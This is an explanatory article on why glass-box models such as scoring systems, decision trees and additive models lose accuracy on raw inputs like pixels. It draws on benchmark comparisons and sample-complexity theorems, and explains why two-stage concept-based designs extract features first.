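# Why glass-box models lose accuracy on raw high-dimensional inputs, and how two-stage designs extract features first

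## Glass-box models, curated features and raw inputs

A glass-box model is a machine-learning model whose whole calculation a person can follow. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a score that adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about a patient. A model whose calculation a person can't follow is called opaque, or a black box. A deep neural network, for example, may contain millions of weights, and a person who could see them all would still be unable to trace why the network classified a particular scan as diseased.

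Glass-box models matter most where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, lending and criminal justice. A doctor or judge who can read the model can catch a mistyped input, notice that the model omits a relevant circumstance, or reject a rule that makes no sense. How much accuracy these models lose depends strongly on the kind of input.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe two extremes of data in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. At one extreme are tables of curated features, which are input variables defined by people and meaningful on their own, such as age or number of past strokes. At the other are raw inputs, which are unprocessed measurements that mean little individually, such as pixels or sensor samples. Rudin and colleagues class an unprocessed medical record as raw data, alongside images and time series. Before the record can become a row in a table, somebody has to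 decide that past strokes are worth counting and then count them.

### The basic model types

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Linear regression uses the sum as its prediction of a quantity, while logistic regression passes the sum through a curve that turns it into a probability. The model is sparse when most coefficients are zero, so only a few inputs affect the prediction. A common way to make a model sparse is the LASSO, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values during training and so pushes many of them to exactly zero.

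A scoring system is a sparse linear model with small whole-number coefficients, which a clinician can add up by hand. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression can produce a bad scoring system. Rudin and colleagues give the example of coefficients of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on down to 0.05. The first two round to 5 and 6 and the rest to 0, which discards small effects that may matter a good deal in combination.

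A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each branch node checks a condition, such as age above 50, and each leaf holds a prediction. The classic algorithm CART, from 1984, builds the tree greedily from the top and never goes back to repair a bad split. Newer methods search for the tree *f* that minimises

(1/n) · Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · (number of leaves of f),

where the zᵢ are the n training cases and C sets how much each extra leaf must improve the fit to earn its place. On Monk 2, a small classic test dataset, CART grew 16 leaves and reached 69.44% test accuracy. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), which solves the problem above, needed 9 leaves and reached 73.15%.

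A rule list is a single if-else chain in which the first condition that holds gives the answer. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, presents a complete rule list for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that draws on more than 130 factors and is widely used in US courts.

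An additive model replaces each coefficient with a learned curve. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of an open-source Microsoft package. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is the curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables, which a reader can view as a heatmap. The link function g depends on the task; for a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually the log of the odds. Without the last sum, the formula describes an ordinary generalized additive model, or GAM.

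The EBM learns its curves by boosting. It cycles through the variables many times, fitting a small correction to the current errors with one variable at a time. The corrections are so small that the order of the variables has no effect. The algorithm also selects pairs of variables for joint terms. After training, each curve is a lookup table. To predict, the model looks up one number per term, adds them, and applies the inverse of g to the total.

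The form is limited because its last sum includes only pairs of features. A tree can express a condition such as "female, with high blood pressure and congenital heart failure" along one path, but an additive model with pair terms cannot represent every such three-way effect. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on data where high-order interactions dominate, but stay competitive with neural networks on tabular datasets, especially small ones.

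### One patient record and one image

Rudin and colleagues reproduce a scoring system that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnea. The right-hand column below applies it to an invented patient, a 64-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32.

| Condition | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | +4 | +4 |
| Hypertension | +4 | +4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | +2 | +2 |
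| Body mass index 40 or over | +2 | 0 |
| Female | −6 | −6 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

A total above 1 means a positive screen, so the clinic should test her. Without the hypertension entry, the total falls to 0 and the screen turns negative, so a doctor who doubts the blood-pressure reading can see that the result depends on it. The doctor can also question the model, for example whether deducting six points for women is reasonable. The same score can be written as an additive model with an age curve that jumps from 0 to 4 at age 60 and a body-mass curve with steps at 30 and 40. An EBM has the same kind of curves, but with finer steps.

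Suppose instead that the input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the task is to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8. The same kind of model now has 784 variables, and a typical line of the table would read "brightness at row 14, column 9 above one half: +2". A reader can still add up the points but cannot judge whether +2 is right, because that pixel means nothing apart from its neighbours. An additive model needs 784 curves, and there are 306,936 possible pairs to consider for joint terms. Sparsity does not solve the problem either. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Accuracy also suffers because of how pixels carry information.

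Engineers usually handle such an input with an encoder, a neural network that turns the raw input into a vector of numbers for later stages to use. A linear classifier trained directly on that vector is called a linear probe. It has the same mathematical form as a scoring system, but it is still opaque because the numbers in the vector, like pixels, have no names. A concept is a high-level feature with a human-readable name, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The two-stage design uses concepts in place of features like the patient's age and blood pressure. The first stage, normally built on an encoder, computes a score for each concept from the raw input, and a transparent second stage decides from those scores. In the strictest version, the concept bottleneck model, the decision depends only on the predicted concepts. A person can then follow the calculation from the concepts onward, but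 a neural network still computes the concepts from the pixels.

### Accuracy on tables of curated features

The second stage of a two-stage design works on a table of features, so results on tabular data show what it might achieve if the first stage extracted those features perfectly. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the most extensive comparison of interpretable models to date in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They started with the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of 450 datasets, and removed synthetic data, problems with more than two classes and datasets with too many missing values. That left 137 regression and 79 binary classification datasets.

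Their sixteen methods comprise nine for regression and seven for classification, with four types appearing in both groups. Besides the linear models, trees and EBMs described above, they include:

- symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula;
- IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks;
- k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases;
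- naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent pieces of evidence.

The team split each dataset four different ways, each time using half the data for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. They tried up to 50 settings per model and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper trees become hard to read. The study took more than 700,000 training runs.

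In regression, the EBM ranked first on its own. Symbolic regression, IGANN and a LASSO with polynomial terms formed the next group, followed by plain linear models, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. In raw scores rather than ranks, the difference between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, even though symbolic regression returns a single written formula. In classification, the EBM had a slight edge and naive Bayes did badly, but the other five models overlapped so heavily that they had no stable order.

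Billa and colleagues also found that simple properties of a dataset explained 64% of the variation in these models' average performance between datasets for regression, but only 28% for classification. Someone with a yes-or-no problem therefore has little choice but to train several models and compare them. Even on tabular data, EBMs, trees and IGANN did worse in regression as the number of features grew, and k-nearest neighbours did much worse, while linear models and symbolic regression were less affected.

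The "interpretability tax" that the paper reports is extra training time. GOSDT took up to a hundred times as long to train as the standard algorithm, and produced much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy. The study compares only models that count as interpretable, so it does not show how much less accurate they are than opaque ones.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by Hand, which found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex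 ones across the UCI repository, a standard collection of datasets.

Nori and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve for individual tables, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random forests, LightGBM and XGBoost are opaque because they all combine large numbers of decision trees.

| Dataset (rows, features) | EBM | Logistic regression | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
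|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303, 13) | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Breast cancer (569, 30) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom churn (7,043, 19) | 0.851 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.850 |
| Adult income (32,561, 14) | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| Credit fraud (284,807, 30) | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.685 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or beats every opaque model on four of the five datasets. However, its developers ran these tests themselves, using default settings for every model. Those settings probably explain LightGBM's low score of 0.685 on credit fraud, since XGBoost, a similar algorithm, reaches 0.981 on the same data.

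### The dispute over a general trade-off

Many writers nonetheless treat lower accuracy as a normal consequence of interpretability. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls this a myth. Her example is a chart from the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability across kinds of model. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that neither axis has a unit. It is also unclear which algorithms could have produced it. She argues that comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of interpretable models.

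She argues, partly from how people build models in practice, that interpretability raises accuracy over the life of a project. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large gains came when the team could read a model, spot a problem in the data, and reprocess it.

Rudin and colleagues develop a further argument from work by Leo Breiman. For many problems, many different models come close to the minimum error, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The larger this set of models, the more likely it is to include one simple enough to read. But the argument does not establish that the set is large for any given problem, and finding the simple model can take heavy computation.

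By contrast, direct measurements show that transparent models often lose accuracy, at least on fixed datasets. One test compared transparent and opaque models on 90 binary classification tables from the Penn collection. The transparent models were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions of at most seven elements; the opaque ones were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and oversized versions of the transparent models. The best opaque model beat the best transparent one on 62 of the 90 tables. The gap between the two, called the "cost of comprehensibility", was small on most tables and very large on a few, and on some the transparent model clearly won. The gap tended to be larger where no straight boundary separates the classes.

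Much of that result is consistent with Rudin and colleagues' position. They accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, and a limit of seven elements is severe. The candidates also did not include additive models, which have performed best among glass-box models elsewhere.

The TabArena results are harder to set aside because the glass-box model there is an EBM with no such size limit. TabArena is a regularly updated benchmark of 51 tables that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. In the first edition, *TabArena* (2025), the EBM reached 1292 after tuning and ensembling (averaging several versions of a model). The leader, a neural network called RealMLP, reached 1569. Under the standard Elo formula, RealMLP would win about 83% of direct comparisons with the EBM. The differences in error are more modest. On average, the best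 method on each table had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. Tuning and ensembling explain much of the gap. With default settings, the EBM (1202) and LightGBM (1206) were nearly level, but tuning and ensembling raised LightGBM's rating by 326 points and the EBM's by only 90.

Tabular foundation models have since taken the lead among opaque methods. These are neural networks that train on a great many tables in advance and then need little or no fitting to a new one. On the TabArena leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), the foundation model Kumo-Tabular has an Elo of 1957, and tuned, ensembled LightGBM has 1411. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also ranks several foundation models far above tuned CatBoost, another method that combines trees. Elo values depend on which models are compared, so the EBM's 1292 from 2025 can't be compared directly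 with these figures. But LightGBM led the EBM by 240 points then and now trails Kumo-Tabular by more than 500, so the gap between glass-box models and the best opaque ones on tables has probably grown.

Part of the disagreement comes from the terms. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) observes that the literature makes strong claims on both sides without an accepted definition of interpretability. The parties also measure different things. Rudin and colleagues deny a general trade-off "when one considers the full data science process", in which people clean the data and redefine features after reading a model. A leaderboard with fixed tables cannot test that claim. The grid project supports it, but a single project is weak evidence for a general rule, and a team could also use a readable model to repair its data and then train an opaque one on the result. For curated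 features, the evidence suggests that a good additive model usually loses little accuracy but seldom matches the best tuned competitor, and that very small models lose a lot of accuracy on a few tables.

The two camps are closer on raw inputs than their argument suggests. Rudin grants that deep learning has "major performance gains" in computer vision, and Rudin and colleagues write that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data. They still maintain that interpretability need not reduce accuracy there, but they add that its definition changes. For images, they have in mind neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples or keep named concepts separate inside the network. A person can follow only part of such a network's calculation. Their claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy therefore does not cover a sparse tree or an additive model that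 takes pixels as its inputs.

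## Why accuracy falls as raw inputs multiply

A sparse tree or additive model that takes pixels as its inputs can fail for four reasons. It may be unable to express the rule that connects the pixels to the answer. It may be able to express the rule but need more examples than anyone has. Even with enough examples, the training algorithm may not find the rule in a reasonable time. Or the model may be accurate but too large for anyone to read. More data can make up for a shortage of examples, but it doesn't help a model that cannot express the rule.

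### A ring of twelve pixels

In a simple example, twelve pixels form a ring, so pixel 12 sits next to pixel 1. Every image has exactly two lit pixels. In class A they are neighbours, and in class B one dark pixel lies between them. The pair can start anywhere on the ring, so each class has 12 images, and all 24 are equally likely.

| | Pixels 1 to 12 |
|---|---|
| An image from class A | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
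| An image from class B | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

Each pixel is lit in 2 of the 12 images in each class, so no pixel is informative on its own. But with a single extracted feature, whether adjacent pixels are lit, a tree with one split or an additive model with one term classifies every image correctly on a ring of any size.

### What the model can express

An additive model without pair terms gives each lit pixel a score, adds the scores, and compares the total with a threshold. Since every pixel is lit equally often in both classes, the average total is the same in both, whatever the scores are. Therefore, no threshold can separate the two classes perfectly.

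The best such model classifies 18 of the 24 images correctly, or 75%. Among pixels 1 to 4, one class A image lights 1 and 2 and another lights 3 and 4, so their scores add up to the points of all four pixels. The scores of the two class B images that light 1 and 3, and 2 and 4, add up to the same total. If the model classified all four images correctly, both A scores would be above the threshold and both B scores below it, so the two totals would differ. The model therefore gets at least one of the four wrong. The ring has 12 such runs of four pixels and each image belongs to two of them, so the model makes at least six errors. Points of −1, −3, −1 and +2, repeated three times around the ring, give exactly six errors if a positive total means class A.

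Ordinary training does even worse. Logistic regression on all 24 images gives every pixel a coefficient of zero because the two classes have the same average image, so it assigns each image a probability of one half. An EBM without pair terms also stays at one half because it corrects its errors one variable at a time.

In the ring example, a model can use pair terms to separate the classes by adding a point for each lit pair of neighbours, which make up 12 of the 66 possible pairs of pixels. But shapes in real images usually involve more than two pixels. Bastian and Rabitz (2018), in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, describe how to write any function as a constant plus a term for each input, each pair, each triple and so on. The full expansion has 2ⁿ terms for n inputs, which is 4,096 for the ring and about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels.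 They report that terms with up to three inputs are enough in most applications, and expect this to work well when the inputs are meaningful in relation to the output.

One of their examples is a function that multiplies n independent inputs with the same distribution. The share of its variation that low-order terms capture depends on the ratio of each input's standard deviation to its mean. With ten inputs of mean 100 and standard deviation 10, their formulas imply that one-variable terms capture 96% of the variation. If the inputs are instead ten pixels, each lit half the time, the product equals 1 only when all ten are lit. One-variable terms then capture 1% of the variation, and adding every pair term raises the total to 5%. An additive model with pair terms would therefore be almost useless for detecting when all ten pixels are lit.

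A tree has no such ceiling if it can grow freely, because with enough splits it can give every image its own leaf. Its limit is depth, since a path with k tests reads at most k inputs. On a ring of d pixels, follow the path on which every tested pixel turns out dark. Each pixel is lit in only two images of each class, so k tests divert at most 2k images of each class from that path. All the other images end in the same leaf and get the same answer, which is wrong for one of the classes. The tree's accuracy therefore cannot exceed

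1/2 + k/d.

An exact tree needs a depth of at least d/2. For the ring of 12, six levels are enough. The tree tests every second pixel until it finds a lit one, then checks the pixels nearby, and has 13 leaves in total. Billa and colleagues also limit their trees to six levels, to keep them readable. A tree of that depth can reach at most 56% accuracy on a ring of 100 pixels and 50.8% on a ring of 784, where guessing gives 50%.

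### How many examples a tree needs

Each split sends an example down one side, so every level of a tree has fewer examples per branch than the level above. With 60,000 training images and even splits, each leaf is down to about one image after 16 levels, and each path has tested at most 16 of the 784 pixels. Training also fits each branch separately. On the ring, images that light pixels 7 and 8 don't help fit the branch that handles pixels 1 and 2, although the same rule applies to both.

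This separation makes trees inefficient even when the rule is a simple sum. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the outcome is one point if X₁ is positive, plus one point if X₂ and X₃ are both positive. Two trees whose outputs are added need three splits in total. A single tree needs at least five, because it has to repeat the X₂ and X₃ tests under both answers to the X₁ test. In general, the single tree has at least as many leaves as the product of the numbers of leaves in the separate trees. The sleep apnea score, for example, takes five lines as a table of points. A tree that returned the same totals would need 24 leaves (2 for age × 2 for hypertension × 3 for body mass index × 2 for sex). For a score with twenty yes-or-no items, the tree would need more than a million.

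Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, turned this inefficiency into a theorem. They consider an outcome that is a sum of smooth curves, one for each of s relevant inputs, plus noise. With n examples, the expected squared error of a single tree cannot shrink faster than

n^(−2/(s+2)).

This is also the best possible rate for an arbitrary smooth function of s inputs, so the tree gains nothing from the function being a sum. The rate reflects the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the data a learner needs as the number of inputs rises. With 10 relevant inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, and with 20 it takes 2,048 times as much. A method designed for additive functions needs about 2.8 times as much in either case, once the dataset is large.

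The theorem holds because each leaf predicts the average of only its own examples. It holds even if someone who knows the true function chooses the splits, so greedy training is not the cause. An additive model estimates the effect of hypertension from every patient in the data, whereas a tree estimates it again in each branch from the few patients who reach it. The proof assumes that one sample determines the splits and another supplies the averages. In simulations with 50 inputs, of which 10 or 20 mattered, ordinary CART trees improved at a similar rate and had somewhat larger errors. Random forests improved faster, but still more slowly than the best additive methods can.

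Extra inputs do less harm to a decision tree than extra depth. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) bounds CART's error with a complexity term proportional to 2^K · log(np), for a tree of depth K with n examples and p inputs. With 60,000 examples, moving from 784 inputs to the 150,528 of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image raises that term by about 30%, while adding one level to the tree doubles it. Trees lose accuracy on raw images mainly because each pixel carries so little information that a path has to test many of them.

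### What a network gains from the layout of the pixels

The clearest theorems about sample size on image-like data compare three types of neural network. In a fully connected network, every unit of the first layer reads every input. In a convolutional network, each unit reads only a small neighbourhood of the image (locality), and all positions use the same weights (weight sharing). A locally connected network has locality but uses different weights at each position. All three are opaque, but the comparison is relevant to glass-box models because trees and additive models, like fully connected networks, treat an image as a list of columns with no layout.

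A fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional one can, by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from training. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove such a difference on exactly the ring task, with d pixels. Their result covers every learning algorithm that is permutation-equivariant, which means that its predictions stay the same if somebody shuffles the columns of the training and test data in the same way. Any such algorithm needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%. A two-layer convolutional network that fits its training examples perfectly needs only

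log₂(1/δ) + 2

examples to make no errors at all with probability 1 − δ. For 99% certainty that is nine examples, however large the ring. The lower bound is trivial for 12 pixels, but it rises to 79 examples for 784 pixels and 15,053 for 150,528.

The proof relies on swapping columns. Suppose that pixels 5, 6 and 7 are unlit in every training image, and that the test image has pixels 5 and 6 lit, which puts it in class A. Swapping columns 6 and 7 leaves every training image unchanged but turns the test image into one with pixels 5 and 7 lit, which belongs to class B. An algorithm that ignores column order must give both test images the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Each training image has only two lit pixels, so a small training set leaves many pixels that are never lit. The convolutional network avoids the problem because what it learns at one position applies at all the others.

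Fully connected networks are permutation-equivariant under most common training methods, including Adam and AdaGrad, if their initial first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution. Li and colleagues prove a stronger bound for algorithms whose predictions also stay the same under any rotation of the data, such as stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian initialization. Their task has 2d random inputs, and the label depends on whether the sum of the squares of the first d inputs is greater than that of the rest. Rotation-equivariant algorithms need on the order of d² examples to learn this task, while a convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d.

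Neither theorem directly covers axis-aligned trees, the ordinary kind that test one input at a time. The d² bound does not apply to them because rotation mixes the inputs together and changes which splits a tree can make. The swapping argument behind the bound for the ring should apply to a version of CART that breaks ties at random, since that version also ignores column order, but Li and colleagues do not discuss trees. Their results do not automatically extend to additive models either. The sum-of-squares task is hard for a fully connected network, yet an additive model can represent its rule exactly, with one parabola per input.

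Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that the sum-of-squares task does not resemble vision, where an object can appear anywhere in a picture. In their own task, an image has k patches of d pixels each. One random patch contains a fixed pattern with a positive or negative sign, and that sign is the label. Random noise of variance σ² is added to the whole image. The last column below applies their results to 784 pixels in 16 patches of 49, with σ² set to 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios are meaningful.

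| Network | Examples needed, in order of magnitude | 16 patches of 49 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²d | 12,544 |
| Locally connected | between σ²kd and σ²k(k+d) | 784 to 1,040 |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k+d) | 65 |

The fully connected network needs more training examples by one factor of k because it must learn where the patches are, and by another because it must learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second. The lower bounds apply to training methods with the corresponding symmetries, including gradient descent, and the upper bounds apply to a particular form of gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer. These theorems don't cover trees either, but a tree that reads pixels has neither locality nor weight sharing.

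### How much computation training needs

CART is fast because it considers one input at a time. At each node, it chooses the input most strongly correlated with the outcome among the examples that reach that node, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. This approach fails when inputs predict the outcome only in combination.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) quantifies how badly CART fails. Its simplest case has random binary inputs and an outcome that depends only on whether the first two are equal (XOR). A tree with four leaves can represent this rule exactly. But neither relevant input correlates with the outcome until the tree has split on the other, so CART's splitting criterion doesn't favor them over the irrelevant inputs and the tree splits more or less at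 random. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the paper's bound gives a less than 5% chance that a given path tests either relevant input. With the same number of inputs and up to about 150 billion examples, the tree's expected error is still at least 90% of the error from a constant guess.

The same paper shows that a program that searched all trees for the best fit would need a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d, whereas greedy training needs exponentially many. Greedy training can also succeed with a logarithmic number if the rule's terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. The rule x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets that condition, but x₁x₂ alone does not. A weak individual signal helps only a little. If the first term is αx₁ with a small α, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α². These results assume that all inputs are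 independent and equally likely to be on or off, which is not true of pixels in a photograph.

The ring is a milder case. No pixel is informative at the root, but after an arbitrary first split on pixel 1, the pixels near it become informative, so CART can make progress if its stopping rule allows a first split that gains nothing. Weak signals cause a different problem when the inputs are continuous. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) notes that CART then tends to split near the edge of a variable's range, which separates only a few examples from the rest.

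A more thorough search soon requires a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues tried to include GOSDT, the optimal-tree method, in their 2022 work on sums of trees, but found that it could not handle datasets as large as theirs, which had up to 116,640 rows. An additive model with pair terms faces a similar problem. A computer can still check all 306,936 pairs in a 784-pixel image one by one. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11.3 billion pairs, and scoring them all on a million images means looking up some 10¹⁶ pairs of values. With triples included, the same image has roughly 570 trillion candidate terms.

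Neural networks can also fail to learn for computational reasons. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, study labels that depend on k consecutive bits of an n-bit input, where k is about log n. Gradient descent learns such a rule with a convolutional network of moderate size, but fails with a fully connected one unless the network is enormous. Their hard case is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of zeros among the k bits is even or odd. A fully connected network's random starting weights treat all arrangements of inputs alike, so ten neighbouring bits are as hard to pick out as any other ten. For 784 bits there are about 2 × 10²² sets of ten, but only 775 runs of ten neighbours. With 10,000 hidden units, the paper's bound puts the expected squared length of the first-layer gradient at the start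 of training below 10⁻¹⁵, so gradient descent has almost no signal to learn from.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that locality is the main source of the convolutional advantage, because a locally connected network does equally well on their task. The relevant bits in that task stay in one place, so sharing weights across positions does not help. Lahoti and colleagues prove that weight sharing does help in a task where the pattern moves. Objects in photographs also appear in different positions, so weight sharing probably matters for them too.

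### How large the model becomes

Even with unlimited data and computing power, a glass-box model of pixels may be too large to read. The table extends the ring to common image sizes. The row on examples gives Li and colleagues' minimum for a permutation-equivariant learner.

| | 12 pixels | 100 pixels | 784 pixels | 150,528 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of an exact tree | 6 | 50 | 392 | 75,264 |
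| Best possible accuracy at depth six | 100% | 56% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Possible pair terms | 66 | 4,950 | 306,936 | 11.3 billion |
| Minimum examples for 25% error | 2 | 10 | 79 | 15,053 |
| Splits needed with "adjacent pixels lit" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Viewing 11.3 billion heatmaps at one per second would take about 359 years. An additive model normally keeps only a few pairs, but on the ring this lowers accuracy. With 784 pixels, a model that kept only ten pairs of neighbours would recognise just 10 of the 784 images in class A. A model that scores only pairs of neighbours needs all 784 pairs to make no errors, and their heatmaps would be identical. A reader who noticed this could replace all the heatmaps with one extracted feature, "adjacent pixels lit".

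The exact tree for 784 pixels is even harder to read. If it is built like the tree for 12 pixels, it needs 785 leaves, and some of its paths contain 392 tests. Each test is easy to understand, but the tree doesn't show the rule that unites them.

### Low-dimensional structure and the choice of coordinates

Models can learn from images because real problems have structure, and often only a few quantities affect the answer. Without that structure, the curse of dimensionality would make learning impossible. At the rate for arbitrary smooth functions, halving the error with 784 inputs would take about 10¹¹⁸ times as much data.

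Trees can exploit this kind of structure when only a few columns are relevant. The rate in the 2021 theorem depends on s, the number of relevant inputs, not on the total number. Tan and colleagues also cite work by Klusowski showing that CART's error on additive functions of a few inputs goes to zero even when the total number of inputs grows exponentially with the sample size. They suggest that this partly explains why people often prefer CART and random forests to k-nearest neighbours, which has no built-in way to ignore irrelevant columns.

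Two numbers fully describe any image of the ring, the position where the lit pair starts and the gap between the two lit pixels. The class depends only on the gap. In a table with those two columns, a tree would need only one split, on the gap. In a table of pixels, an exact tree has to test at least six of the 12 columns, and that minimum grows with the size of the ring. Both tables contain the same images and labels, and differ only in their coordinates, meaning the choice of columns.

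The same thing happens in ordinary tables. Suppose a patient's risk rises when systolic blood pressure exceeds diastolic by more than 60. A tree with separate columns for the two pressures can only approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits. With the difference added as a column, the tree needs only one split. People who build medical tables make many such choices before anyone trains a model, which helps explain why glass-box models do well on curated features.

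The new coordinates still have to be computed from the pixels. For the ring, a programmer can write the rule for "adjacent pixels lit" in one line. Nobody can write such a rule for a bone spur in an X-ray, so a two-stage design has to learn it, usually with a network that has locality and weight sharing built in. The second stage can then be small, but it depends on someone having chosen features that contain the information required for the decision.

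## Measured accuracy on raw images and sensor recordings

Glass-box models lose some accuracy on handwritten digits and most of it on photographs. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) reports results for single decision trees, random forests and XGBoost on the pixels of four standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, both as 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The Celeb-A task is to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. The last column gives the best neural network result that the paper cites from other work.

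| Collection | Guessing | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 86.00% | 94.18% | 97.74% | 99.87% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 79.97% | 84.42% | 90.81% | 96.91% |
| Celeb-A | 50% | 85.18% | 92.45% | 96.45% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 30.46% | 43.03% | 55.41% | 99.5% |

The 69-point gap on CIFAR-10 overstates the difference between the model types, because the network had trained on other images beforehand and the tree had not. A single tree does better on Celeb-A, classifying 85% of the images correctly, even though each has 9,701 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024. Celeb-A is an easier task because it has only two classes. Its faces also tend to sit in the same part of the picture, so a given pixel carries more consistent information.

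The paper does not list depths for its ordinary trees, but other MNIST experiments do. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained trees of several depths alongside a convolutional network that reached 99.25% accuracy. The last column of their results is for trees trained to imitate the network.

| Depth | Most leaves possible | Trained on labels | Trained to imitate the network |
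|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 68.49% | 71.19% |
| 7 | 128 | 75.34% | 76.85% |
| 8 | 256 | 80.07% | 81.25% |
| 9 | 512 | 83.04% | 85.12% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 84.50% | 86.55% |
| No limit | no limit | 87.4% | 88.28% |

A decision tree trained on labels misreads almost one digit in three at depth six, the limit that Billa and colleagues set for readability. Liu and colleagues stopped at depth ten because they consider deeper trees extremely hard for people to comprehend. In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues (2019) let CART grow much further before pruning it, and it reached 88% accuracy on MNIST with 800 to 900 leaves and a depth of 18 or 19. They also list results for a smaller collection of handwritten digits with 64 inputs. A method that searches for the best possible tree, but can only handle a depth of four, reached 54.7%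 on that collection, and CART reached about 85% with more than 100 leaves.

These tests cover only trees, but they give indirect evidence about linear and additive models. *Deep Trees* also includes a tree whose leaves each contain a linear classifier over all the pixels. A single linear classifier is the special case in which every leaf has the same classifier. The tree reached only 53.29% on CIFAR-10, so a linear classifier alone would probably do worse. An EBM would be unlikely to beat XGBoost's 55.41%, because each of its terms can use only one or two pixels.

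### Soft decision trees and distillation

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried to close the gap by changing how a tree splits. Each node of their tree looks at the whole image and gives a probability of going right instead of a firm yes or no:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)).

Here x is the list of pixel values, wᵢ holds one learned weight per pixel, and bᵢ is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and β controls how sharply the probability changes. Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed set of probabilities Q^ℓ for the ten digits. The chance P^ℓ(x) of reaching leaf ℓ is the product of the probabilities along its path.

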